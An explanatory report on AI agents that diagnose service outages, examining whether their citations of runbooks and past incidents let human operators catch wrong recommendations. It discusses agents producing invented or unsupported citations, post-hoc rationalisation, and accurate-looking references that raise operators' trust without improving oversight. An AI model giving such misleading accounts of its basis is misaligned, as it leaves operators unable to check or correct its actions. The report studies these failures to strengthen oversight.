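# Tracing AI incident-response recommendations to runbooks and past incidents: does it give operators real oversight?

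## What does it mean to trace an AI's incident advice to runbooks and past incidents?

Traceability, in incident response, means that a person can follow each recommendation back to the documents, past incidents and measurements behind it. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that chooses its own next steps, such as running a query, towards a goal someone has set. These agents now investigate failures in running computer services, and many cite a written procedure or an earlier failure as the reason for a recommendation. The references are meant to help engineers catch bad recommendations by giving them something to check, but they may mostly make recommendations easier to accept.

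### The people and the documents

An incident is a period when a service misses its owners' performance target or is at credible risk of missing it. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, tie that judgement to explicit targets. For example, a shop might require 99.9% of checkout requests to finish within two seconds. When monitoring software detects a breach, it alerts the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond. That engineer is usually the operator, the person answerable for the service during the incident.

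*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents in network and IT operations, divides the work into five stages: detect, triage, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Triage determines how serious the problem is and who should handle it. Mitigation restores service without necessarily removing the cause. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of events that an operator could have acted on, which may not be the component that looks worst on the dashboard.

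Operators have runbooks for known kinds of incident. A runbook lists which symptoms to look for, which queries to run, which command usually helps, and whom to call if it doesn't. Google calls these playbooks, and elsewhere they are called troubleshooting guides; the equivalent in IT support is the knowledge article. After an incident, the team writes a post-incident report, or postmortem, with a timeline, the cause as far as anyone established it, and the steps that restored the service. The report becomes a precedent when somebody cites it as a reason to act the same way in a new incident.

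These documents are less reliable than they sound. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper on site reliability engineering (the profession of keeping large services running), that much of what responders did is spread across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. Google built an AI system specifically to reconstruct the sequence. Agents also write some of the documents, so a citation to the organisation's own knowledge can lead back to text that another agent wrote. In Google's shorter summary, also titled *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser describe agents that draft postmortems and generate new playbooks from incidents. Drafting runbooks is now a common job for agents, according to a survey by the monitoring company Splunk that Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*.

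Agents usually start work when an alert arrives. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes a product that automatically investigates when an alarm or ticket arrives, reads measurements, logs, code changes and release history, and then proposes a root cause and a mitigation plan. Google's equivalent for alerts has about two minutes to gather related anomalies, recent releases and similar past incidents. Teams using Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can add runbooks to its knowledge base as text files. Microsoft explains that the agent then weighs its findings against past incidents and the knowledge base, so the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and extra capacity in another.

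### What an agent may do

An agent that only advises retrieves material, summarises it and recommends something, and a person does the rest. An agent with read-only access chooses its own queries and uses the results to decide what to look at next, but cannot alter anything. An agent with more authority can change the live system, for example by restarting a server, undoing a release or moving traffic elsewhere. It then matters a great deal whether the agent has to stop at an approval gate, a point where it waits for a person to say yes.

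(Published schemes number these degrees differently. "Level 2" means read-only investigation for Zhao and colleagues, and changes with human approval for Google.)

Zhao and colleagues attach minimum safeguards to each level. For agents that advise, these include citations. For agents that change the system under supervision, the safeguards are instead checked preconditions, a preview of the change, explicit approval and a way to roll back. On that view, citations help make advice acceptable, but they are not enough to justify running an action.

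By late 2026, agents routinely investigate incidents but much less often make changes without a human decision. In the Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals, 62% frequently relied on agents to work out why their systems broke, though the published figure does not separate plain advice from read-only investigation. At nine Amazon Ads teams, an average of 86% of tickets received an automated root cause analysis in April and May 2026, according to the company's internal data. AWS says those teams have just begun experimenting with agents that ship the fixes themselves.

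The best figures on whether companies let AI change live systems are rough. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 77% of companies hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, of 140 respondents in August, 27% already let some low-risk agents change production without human review, while 35% ruled this out for the foreseeable future. Those respondents selected themselves, and the question covered all production changes, including ordinary releases, so the results are weak evidence about incidents in particular. Most research prototypes also stop short of making changes. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 gave advice, six investigated and two made changes.

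Products vary in how much they let an agent do without human approval. Google's AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. AWS DevOps Agent could make changes by August 2026, but Classmethod's hands-on test, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, found that every write operation needed new approval. Microsoft's documentation recommends review mode, which has an approve-or-deny step, for production incidents, but lists autonomous mode as the default for an incident response plan. The start-up NeuBird goes furthest, with a product launched in December 2026 that makes an agent the incident commander and calls people in when it needs their judgement, according to an interview with the company's president in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026).

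### An invented example, and four kinds of trace

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service at 14:00. By 14:20 checkout takes six seconds instead of one, and an alert goes off. The agent finds that the cache servers, which keep copies of often-used data so that the database doesn't have to fetch it each time, have almost run out of memory. It recommends restarting them, citing a runbook that prescribes a restart for a full cache and an incident from March in which a restart brought checkout back to normal. Both sources are real, and the agent has described them correctly. But the new release caused the slowdown, because its code writes data to the cache and never clears it. A restart would help for perhaps half an hour, whereas rolling back the release would end the incident.

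The fault resembles an example from Zhao and colleagues, in which a restart eases the delay but leaves the cause in place. The request for approval is also realistic. In a sample from Microsoft, a service runs slowly because of high memory usage, the agent proposes a restart with 30 to 60 seconds of possible downtime, and the operator sees two buttons. That sample message doesn't refer to any source. The agent in the invented case does refer to a source, but it is still wrong.

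Four different things can count as a trace of its advice:

| Kind of trace | In the checkout example | What the operator can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a document | The runbook for a full cache | Does the organisation have a procedure that prescribes this action, and under what conditions? |
| Link to a past incident | The March report | Has something similar happened before, and what did people do about it? |
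| Evidence link | The query that returned the cache's memory use | Is this claim about the present incident true? |
| Log of the agent's steps | The queries the agent ran between the alert and the recommendation | What did the agent look at, and what did it leave out? |

Runbooks and past incidents describe other occasions, so neither can show applicability, which is whether the conditions for using a step or a precedent hold today. Zhao and colleagues point out that a procedure that resolved one incident can become unsafe after a change in architecture or storage. They want each runbook and incident record to list the service versions it applies to, its owner, the date it was last validated and the preconditions it assumes. Incident Memory, a system that turns past incidents into recommendations, has the same weakness. The paper describing it, *Incident Memory* (2026), lists mixed root causes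 and changing procedures among the cases that remain difficult.

An evidence link points to data from the current incident. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that includes a section of such evidence in every report. One entry might give a server address that appears in 15.3% of error logs, along with its share of the logs from successful requests. An engineer can check both figures in the log database before acting. In the checkout case, a link like this would correctly confirm that the cache is nearly full, but checking that number would not show that the full cache is only a symptom.

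To find an omission, the operator needs the log of the agent's steps. If the agent never queried the release history, a list of its queries will show that, but the runbook and the March report won't. Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for an action and their confidence. In such a log, the software around the model records queries and commands as they run, but the model itself writes the reasons. A stated reason or a cited runbook may not have influenced the recommendation. Researchers call a citation faithful if it did.

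### The case for traceability

Supporters of tracing start from the observation that a large share of incidents are recurrences. *TSG Suggester* (2026), which presents a system for recommending troubleshooting guides, relies on this observation. For these incidents, a correct procedure already exists and somebody only has to find it. If so, an agent that points to the procedure offers more than a fluent explanation, because colleagues usually wrote the text about this very system, and the operator may have used it before. The operator also knows things the model was never given, such as that the team replaced half the cache servers last month. Checking a page of instructions against that knowledge should take far less time than repeating the investigation. Engineers call the time they spend double-checking an agent's reasoning the "verification tax", and a good reference ought to lower it.

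Practitioners ask for this traceability. In Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,300 people who monitor software systems, 95% said it was at least "somewhat important" that AI show its reasoning, including sources, query logic and confidence levels. Engineers who used *Log-Insight* said that being able to verify individual hints was the key to adopting it. They opened the evidence even when they trusted the conclusion, to get a feel for the incident and choose what to look at next. This behavior supports traceability better than the survey figure does, because it shows that people use the evidence as well as want it.

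A piece in APMdigest, a trade publication, argues that AI in this field must be explainable before it can become autonomous, because no team will trust a system that cannot explain how it reached its conclusion. This is a plausible prediction about what teams will accept, but it doesn't show that autonomy would be safe, since a team can come to trust a system without getting better at catching its mistakes.

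### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust is how far the operator expects the agent to be right, and reliance is acting on its recommendations. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Oversight is the operator's ability to notice a wrong recommendation and stop or correct it in time. An operator can have plenty of trust and very little oversight, and good references can produce this combination.

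For example, suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. Without citations, an operator approves 72 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. With citations, the same operator approves 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The operator now trusts the agent more and makes 89 correct decisions instead of 76, counting both approvals and refusals. But the operator stops only one of the ten wrong actions, down from four. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong action does. Neither an approval rate nor a satisfaction survey would show that the operator is stopping fewer wrong actions.

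Few organisations could tell which side of it they are on. More than half of the professionals in the Splunk survey had no way to measure whether their agents' answers are correct. While 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% said they could reliably catch it, and that figure is self-reported. In the other survey that Pogorelec covers, 51% said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance.

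The distinction matters most when a company decides to remove the approval gate. Microsoft advises customers to watch an agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch to autonomous mode for the patterns they consistently approve. A run of approvals shows that operators relied on the agent, but it is evidence that the agent was right only if they would have refused when it was wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a different condition at Google, where an agent gains autonomy after sustained success against cases that human experts have verified. Suppose the operator in the checkout example approves the restart, sees response times recover and turns to other work. That approval counts in the agent's favour under Microsoft's approach, but the restart counts as a miss under Google's because the verified answer is to roll back the release.

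## How does a system get from an alert to a recommendation with citations?

The agent in the checkout example can cite a runbook and the March report only because other software first gave the model those texts. In the usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the retrieved text to the model's prompt, the input it works from, before the model answers. The search therefore partly determines what the model will recommend.

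### From the alert to a few passages

An alert is a short, structured message that gives the measurement, the threshold it crossed, the service and the time. Some alerts link directly to a document. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe an Amazon Web Services team where every automated alarm must link to its own troubleshooting page. According to Tai, in *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate*, Datadog's agent starts by reading any runbooks linked to the alert, along with its own past investigations of the same monitor. Such links are exact, but someone has to make them in advance, and a page on slow checkouts can only list the causes known when it was written.

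Without a link, the system needs a query to search with. A program can use the alert's text unchanged, or a model can rewrite it and add early findings. In the checkout case, the query might be "checkout slow, cache memory nearly full". It doesn't mention the 14:00 release because the monitors behind the alert measure response times and memory.

Well before the incident, a program has cut the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. An embedding model has turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system now does the same to the query and scores every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

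cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. A score near 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

Real vectors contain many numbers (1,536 in D'Antonio and Xie's system), but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose they stand for how much a text concerns cache memory, slow checkouts and new releases, although no single number in a real embedding has such a simple meaning. The query is then (4, 3, 0), and the runbook's instruction to restart the cache servers is (8, 4, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4×8 + 3×4 + 0×1 = 44. The vectors' lengths are 5 and 9, so the score is 44/(5×9), or about 0.98.

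Suppose also that two paragraphs later, the same runbook has a warning to check any release from the past hour before restarting. The splitting program has made that warning a separate passage.

| Passage | Vector | Score for a query without the release (4, 3, 0) | Score for a query with the release (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-cache runbook: restart instruction | (8, 4, 1) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
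| March incident report | (4, 8, 1) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Runbook for payment timeouts | (1, 3, 0) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Full-cache runbook: warning about releases | (2, 1, 2) | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Runbook for rolling back a release | (2, 3, 6) | 0.49 | 0.86 |

If the system keeps the top three results and the query leaves out the release, the model gets the restart instruction, the March report and an irrelevant page about payments. A restart is the obvious recommendation, and both of its citations will be accurate. With the release in the query, the top three are the warning, the restart instruction and the rollback runbook. The system searches the same documents in both cases, so the difference comes from the query, before the model does any reasoning.

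Keeping five passages, as D'Antonio and Xie do, would have kept the warning here, but only because the invented shop has just five passages. Some systems also set a minimum score. *STAIR* (2026), an agent for responding to security incidents, discards past records with a similarity below 0.05, and every passage in the table scores well above that. Raising the minimum wouldn't help much, because the score measures whether two texts concern the same things, so "restart the cache" and "do not restart the cache" can get nearly the same score.

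Splitting guides can break up warnings, and An, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nissist* that it can also disrupt the sequence of steps often needed to fix an incident. In their system, built at Microsoft, a model rewrites each guide as small linked records. Each record has a purpose, an action, and a link from the action's possible results to the next step, which keeps the steps in order. The search looks only at the purposes, because the text of a fix may not resemble the symptom it cures. Another model call picks the relevant records, and if there are none, the system reports to the engineer that the incident is beyond its scope. But a citation to one of these records leads to a model's rewriting of the guide, which may have lost the warning.

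A program then assembles the prompt from the instructions, the alert, any measurements and the retrieved passages, each with an identifier such as "runbook 12, section 3". The model writes its recommendation and puts identifiers after the statements they are meant to support. The interface turns these citation markers into links. A marker can also point to the agent's own work, as in Datadog's chat, where citations link to a particular point in the investigation. The model generates markers like any other text, so it can cite a document that doesn't exist or put a real marker after the wrong sentence. Software can easily check that the document exists.

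### Past incidents and their age: RCACopilot

Past incidents are harder to search than runbooks, because incidents that set off the same alert can have different causes. Microsoft researchers described an influential early approach, RCACopilot, in 2023. As Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, explain, on-call engineers build a "handler" for each type of alert, a fixed workflow that collects logs, error traces and measurements. An embedding model trained on the service's own incidents turns the collected data into a vector. The system then compares the new incident *a* with each past incident *b*:

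similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + d(a, b)) × e^(−α × |T(a) − T(b)|)

Here *d* is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, *T* is the date of an incident, and *α* sets how quickly the score falls as incidents age. The first factor is 1 when the descriptions are identical and shrinks as they diverge. An *α* of 0.3 worked best in the tests. If dates are measured in days, the second factor halves roughly every 2.3 days, falling to 0.74 after one day, 0.12 after a week and 0.0025 after 20 days. A perfect match from 20 days ago would score lower than an incident from yesterday unless the newer incident's vector were almost 300 units away.

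On the email service that the researchers studied, 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days, so this is less extreme than it looks. RCACopilot also takes its five precedents from five different categories of cause, so a run of near-identical incidents cannot fill all five places.

Still, the formula uses age as a rough stand-in for applicability. If the March report were 30 days old, its weight would be about 0.0001 however well it matched. An incident from the morning of the checkout failure would get full weight, even though it happened before the 14:00 release changed the system.

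A model then condenses each incident's data to 120 to 140 words. The final prompt lists the retrieved incidents as lettered options, with "Unseen incident" as option A. The model must pick the one most likely to share the new incident's root cause and explain why. The researchers collected 653 incidents from one year and held back a quarter of them for testing. With GPT-4, RCACopilot put 76.6% of the test incidents in the right category, but it scored only 0.533 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally. Without any past incidents in the prompt, GPT-4 categorized only 2.6% correctly. That gap overstates how much the past incidents improved the model's diagnosis, because without them it had no access to the team's names for the categories.

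In the year's data, 163 of the 653 incidents, about a quarter, had a cause the team had not recorded before, so there was no correct precedent to find.

### What has changed since

RCACopilot follows a fixed sequence in which the handler collects data, the search runs once and the model answers. Newer agents can search more than once. For example, an agent that checks the release history partway through can search the runbooks again with the release in its query. The two score columns in the table differ because only one query includes the release. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of these agents' advantage to the extra evidence they gather, and less to better reasoning over the same evidence.

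Some builders have dropped embeddings. The incident agent from iLert keeps its knowledge as plain text and searches it step by step, according to SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026). *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support for letting a model do the searching. In its question-answering system for medical guidelines, a model chose sections from short summaries. It found the right section more often than embedding or keyword search did, and it returned fewer sections. However, another model had written the test questions from those same guidelines, so each question had a section that answered it, which may not be true of a real alert.

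Past records can now be evidence against an action as well as for it. *STAIR* retrieves up to three records in which a response worked and, separately, up to three in which it was high-risk. RCACopilot retrieves incidents by their likely cause, and its prompt includes no information about whether the fix worked.

### An agent at work: the Kiro team's account

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is one of the fuller descriptions of a current agent. Amazon's Kiro team sells a coding agent and runs the servers that carry its users' requests to various AI models. The team also uses the agent to work on its own alarms. A program watches the ticket queue and starts a separate agent session for each ticket.

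The agent's prompt contains an index of 107 playbooks, each covering one situation, but not the playbooks themselves. When a ticket matches an entry, the agent opens that playbook and reads all of it. Somarouthu writes that putting everything in the prompt fails at about the tenth runbook, because the instructions for alarms that didn't fire use up the space. Reading the whole playbook also keeps each warning with the instruction it applies to. However, the agent may never open a playbook if its index entry describes the situation badly. The agent can also search a separate archive of hundreds of write-ups of past investigations.

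The agent's credentials for the company's cloud accounts are read-only. Reads make up 96.9% of all its tool calls, and the team can require a check before the rest run. When a judgement is ambiguous, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

In the main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from one model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis, the alternatives it had ruled out and a recommended next step within 13 minutes and 35 seconds. Every claim it posts links to the query that produced it. In an incident a week earlier, for example, the agent matched each error to its routing record and found that 96.5% came from two groups of servers, and an engineer can open that query to repeat the count.

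Checking the conclusion is harder. The Sunday diagnosis left open two possible causes, a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and the engineer had to read the brief and decide.

The team also feeds what it learns back into the system. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every future session. Closed tickets go into the archive in condensed form. After a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or a change to an existing one, which people review.

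This loop has failed at least once. The step that captures lessons accepted whatever text was pending, so raw ticket comments went into the store as lessons. Somarouthu reports that the team fixed this by checking that each entry has the required form and by running a nightly job that prunes the store. A check on form would catch a stray comment but not a well-formed lesson that is wrong, such as "for a full checkout cache, restart the servers", which would then go into every later session. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that an incorrect diagnosis, once stored, can be used to support the next one. They want such stores to keep verified outcomes and expiry dates. They also found no study showing that an agent's stored experience made a later incident cheaper to resolve.

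### Three ways to attach a citation

A system can search for sources after the model has written its answer, have the model write the citations along with the answer, or limit the model to choosing among documented steps, each of which already has a source.

A system that searches afterwards takes each finished sentence and looks for text that supports it. At best, this guarantees that supporting text exists somewhere in the collection. It can't show that the text played any part in the recommendation, and it is close to systematic post-rationalization, where a model settles on an answer and then attaches a source that seems to fit.

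*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations after the text is written with writing them alongside it. The study measured coverage, the share of expected sources that the answer cited, and a "correctness" score that combines precision and recall against a reference list. (Elsewhere in this report, correctness means that the source supports the statement.) On a fact-checking dataset, citations written with the text scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected sources, while citations added later scored 75% and covered 74%. On a set of open-ended questions, citations added later did better on both correctness (42% against 21%) and coverage (75% against 37%).

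The researchers recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. For incident response that seems to me too quick a conclusion.

Nearly all the methods ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, and they differed in other ways besides when they added the citations. The measures also score how well a method finds the expected sources, but an operator deciding on a restart needs to know what the advice is based on.

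If the model writes citations as it generates its answer, and software checks each marker against the retrieved passages, a citation shows at least that the source was available to the model. Quotations allow a stricter check, because a program can compare them with the source word for word. In the medical test, Zhang and colleagues told fourteen models to follow each claim with a section identifier and an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but another model judged that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the other claims had partial support. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Better quotations from the same sections would have raised Opus 5's rate to 85.1%, so the sections mostly contained the support, but the model quoted too little of it. In the checkout case, a genuine quotation of "restart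 the cache servers" would pass the program's check even if the model had written that a restart will end the incident.

Instructing a model to quote exactly is a weaker safeguard than checking the quotes with software. *FixItFlow* (2026) generates troubleshooting guides from past incidents, and its prompt forbids any command that does not appear verbatim in engineers' earlier comments. If the model follows this instruction, each command is one that an engineer wrote down during an incident, but it may not have worked.

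The tightest link comes from restricting what the agent can recommend. Suppose the shop numbers its runbook steps and the agent can output only a number. Software then looks up the step and displays its text and source, so the model can't invent or misquote a command. RCACopilot's lettered options do something similar for past incidents. *ARBITER* (2026) applies a similar restriction to actions on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Its planner picks from a finite list, and fixed rules govern approval, execution and rollback. In *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent follows a graph of steps that a model extracted beforehand from a troubleshooting guide, so the link to the guide is only as good as the extraction.

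None of this shows that a step applies to the incident. The cache restart is a valid numbered step but the wrong one here. A closed list also needs an option like RCACopilot's "Unseen incident", or the agent will have to choose a properly sourced step for a problem that no runbook covers. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a system for responding to cyberattacks that places no restriction on the form of an action. The system takes identifiers from the logs, such as a vulnerability's catalogue number, and looks them up in outside databases, so it can recommend a specific remedy for a flaw discovered after the model's training. But the model writes that remedy freely, so the lookup alone doesn't tie each part of it to a source.

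### What drops out along the way

Some information is lost before any search begins. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) worked with 101,308 incidents from a large cloud company. They removed embedded images, because the models could read only text, and long stack traces (lists of the function calls a program was executing when it failed), because some ran to more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments). A model then summarised what remained. But a screenshot of a memory graph climbing from 14:00 onwards might be the only thing that distinguishes two similar incidents, and the searchable version would not include it.

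Shortening the diagnostic data can improve results. RCACopilot scored 0.766 with summaries and 0.689 with the full data, and adding the alert's details to the full data lowered the score to 0.525. A model can overlook what matters in a long prompt, so a designer can't solve the problem simply by retrieving everything.

Nothing in the answer shows that the search missed a document. In the checkout example, the operator sees two accurate citations and no sign that a rollback runbook exists. The quoted passage also leaves out the warning about releases, which the operator will see only by opening the full text of the cited runbook.

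The model can also fail to cite a source in its prompt. When the query includes the release, the prompt contains the warning, the restart instruction and the rollback runbook. The model might still recommend a restart and cite only the instruction, and the operator would not know that the prompt also contained contrary advice. Similarly, the Kiro system adds corrections to every session, and these can influence which queries the agent runs without appearing in the links from claims to queries. To find these omissions, an operator would need a list of everything in the prompt as well as the cited sources.

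## Does the cited source support the action, and is the source itself right?

An operator who opens the runbook behind a recommended restart needs to check whether it contains what the agent attributed to it, whether its conditions hold in this incident, and whether it still describes the system correctly. Most published tests cover only the first check, called citation correctness, which a judge can assess from the agent's statement and the document alone. Checking the conditions also requires data from the current incident, and spotting an outdated runbook requires knowing what has changed since it was written.

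### Counting supported statements

Suppose a careless version of the checkout agent backs its recommendation with five statements:

| Statement | Citations | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cache servers' memory is 97% full | Memory query; dashboard | Yes; yes |
| The full-cache runbook prescribes a restart | Runbook; March report | Yes; no (the report doesn't mention the runbook) |
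| A full cache can slow down checkout | Runbook | Yes |
| In March, a restart restored checkout within two minutes | March report | No (the report gives a longer time) |
| A restart won't lose any orders | None | No source to check |

Researchers usually score such an answer on citation recall and citation precision. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines citation recall as the share of claims that their cited sources support. A claim that needs a citation and has none counts as a failure, so recall here is three out of five, or 60%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, here four out of six, or 67%.

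Both scores weight every statement equally. The mistake about March is minor, but an operator who wrongly believes the last statement could erase customers' orders. If the agent had written only the first three statements, without the stray citation, it would have scored 100% on both measures while recommending the wrong action.

### How often citations fail

The published test closest to a runbook library comes from Bloomberg, where 55 people in operations, legal, support and other roles tried an assistant that answers questions from the company's own documents. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant sometimes made up plausible links. It also linked to real documents that didn't contain the text in question, which the paper calls citation drift. The researchers then tested two Llama models on about 500 of the users' questions. With a simple instruction to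 cite sources, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's had at least one link to a page that the search had not returned. Telling the smaller model to cite a source after every sentence raised its rate to 54%. Requiring more citations may therefore produce more bad ones, at least with a weak model, though both models tested are now old.

Ordinary software can check each link against the pages the search returned and remove any that don't match. In Kabra and colleagues' system, a model first copies out passages, and a program compares the five-word sequences in each passage with those in the document cited as its source. If more than 70% match, the passage stays. If only some match, the program keeps the matching part. If none match, it searches the other retrieved documents for the passage, then corrects the link or drops the passage. A model then writes the answer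 from what is left. In the test, this system produced no links to pages outside the search results.

Matching words don't guarantee the same meaning. If a 24-word passage leaves out a "not" near the middle, only four of its 20 five-word sequences fail to match the source. The other 80% still match, so a warning against a restart could pass the check as an instruction to restart.

Other tests cover answers drawn from the public web. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then compared each cited claim with the linked page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines 3,474 of the machine-written answers (AI Overviews) that Google Search gives to medical questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises Wu and colleagues' earlier test of GPT-4o with web search.

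| Source | Setting | What the researchers counted | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Web research reports by 11 leading closed models | Cited claims | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Web research reports by three open-source systems | All claims that need a source | 7%, 29% and 59% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Google's AI Overviews on medical questions | Cited statements | About half |
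| *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* | GPT-4o with web search | All statements | About 70% |

These figures depend heavily on the method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94% for commercial research agents on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions. Onweller and colleagues and Hirsch and colleagues also drew on this set, but the studies tested different systems and counted citations differently. Hirsch and colleagues count a missing citation as a failure. On a larger sample, their best system had a precision of about 88% and a recall of about 65%, so most of its citations were good but many claims lacked an adequate one. Onweller and colleagues' software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a sentence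 that the citation was never meant to cover can count as a bad citation.

More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both, and reading web pages differs from querying a company's logs. Still, incident agents also make many queries before writing anything, so their builders should test for the same decline.

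A quick look at the source would not have exposed most of these errors. At least 94% of the leading models' links worked, and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. An operator making a similarly quick check would click on a citation, see the heading "Full cache" and approve the restart.

A second model could check the citations, but it may miss some errors. *Is this Citation on Point? (2026)* tests this on legal writing, where a database lookup can largely deal with invented cases but it is harder to spot a real case that doesn't support the point. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, missed 40% of one such type of error in court opinions. When prompts directed the models to the cited page, they caught more of the hard errors but also raised more false alarms. Many of the percentages in the table come from automatic judges, which can also make mistakes, so they need some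 caution. When Hirsch and colleagues compared their judge with people on 50 sentences, the verdicts matched exactly on 76%.

### An accurate quotation that doesn't apply

A runbook step is a conditional instruction. In the checkout example, the step is roughly "if the cache is full and nobody has released new code in the past hour, restart the cache servers." A correct citation establishes that the organisation's runbook contains this instruction, but not that both conditions are met.

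At 14:20 the cache is nearly full, so half of the condition holds. But the release went out 20 minutes earlier, so the other half fails, and the runbook doesn't support an immediate restart, however accurately the agent quotes it. An operator who reads the warning still has to look up when the last release went out.

This runbook has a warning, but its author might have left it out, assuming that a cache fills up gradually under ordinary traffic because it always had. A restart would still be the wrong response to code that never clears its data, and the operator would have to know why a restart normally works to catch the error.

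In longer guides, the same symptom can lead to different actions. Mao and colleagues describe a real Microsoft guide for a drop in a service's availability. The engineer first checks the fastest-rising error against a list of known issues. If it isn't there, the engineer checks whether the error comes from recently changed code. If it does, the remedy is to roll back the release. If it doesn't, the engineer compares the service's availability with that of a service it depends on. If the two have moved together, the ticket goes to that service's team. Otherwise, the guide ends without a diagnosis and an engineer has to investigate further.

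An agent could accurately cite this guide to support either a rollback or handing the ticket to another team. To tell which is right, the operator needs the results of the guide's checks. A useful citation for the rollback would link to evidence that the error came from a file in the latest release. Software can compare some of these results with the guide's conditions before the recommendation reaches the operator, if somebody has written the conditions precisely enough.

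Often nobody has checked whether the cited source is right. Mao and colleagues had researchers and engineers go through 92 heavily used guides from nine teams, line by line. Problems with clarity and precision made up 37.4% of the faults they found, and one of the two most common kinds was a condition that nobody could measure. "If memory use is high" would be an example. An operator can't verify that such a condition holds, and two careful operators could disagree about it.

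Another 27.2% of the faults concerned database instructions, most often queries with hard-coded values such as a time range. These faults can also make an evidence link misleading. Suppose the shop's runbook has a memory query that still covers the morning of the March incident. If the agent runs it unchanged, the link will work and the numbers will be genuine, but they will be from that morning. The operator has to check the time range as well as the result.

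Agents don't always follow the instructions they cite. Mao and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote their own query instead of using the guide's template, or left out one of the template's conditions. A citation to "step 1" would then be misleading even if step 1 was the right place to start, because the agent didn't carry it out as written.

### Why precedents mislead

Past incidents provide even less information than runbooks about when to use an action, though they seem more persuasive because they show the action in use. A search usually finds incidents with symptoms like the current one's, but similar symptoms can have different causes. For example, a full cache looks much the same whether heavy traffic or faulty code has filled it.

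Suppose the shop has had ten earlier incidents with a full cache and a slow checkout. Heavy traffic caused eight, and faulty releases caused two. Going by the symptoms alone, a restart looks right 80% of the time. But both of the incidents caused by faulty releases began within an hour of a release, and only one of the traffic incidents did. Today's incident also began soon after a release, and the three past incidents that share this feature favor a rollback by two to one.

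Three incidents are weak evidence, and the operator should still check whether memory use began to climb at 14:00. But one fact about today's incident reversed what the record supports. A search on symptoms alone would probably have returned several of the traffic incidents, and citing five of them would not have supported a restart any more strongly than citing one.

The March report may also be wrong about whether the restart worked. Suppose it lists the restart at 09:10 and the recovery at 09:15. If a flash sale ended at 09:12, checkout might have recovered anyway. Or another engineer might have switched off a resource-intensive feature at 09:08 without recording it. People under pressure try several fixes at once, and whoever writes the report may credit the last or most memorable one.

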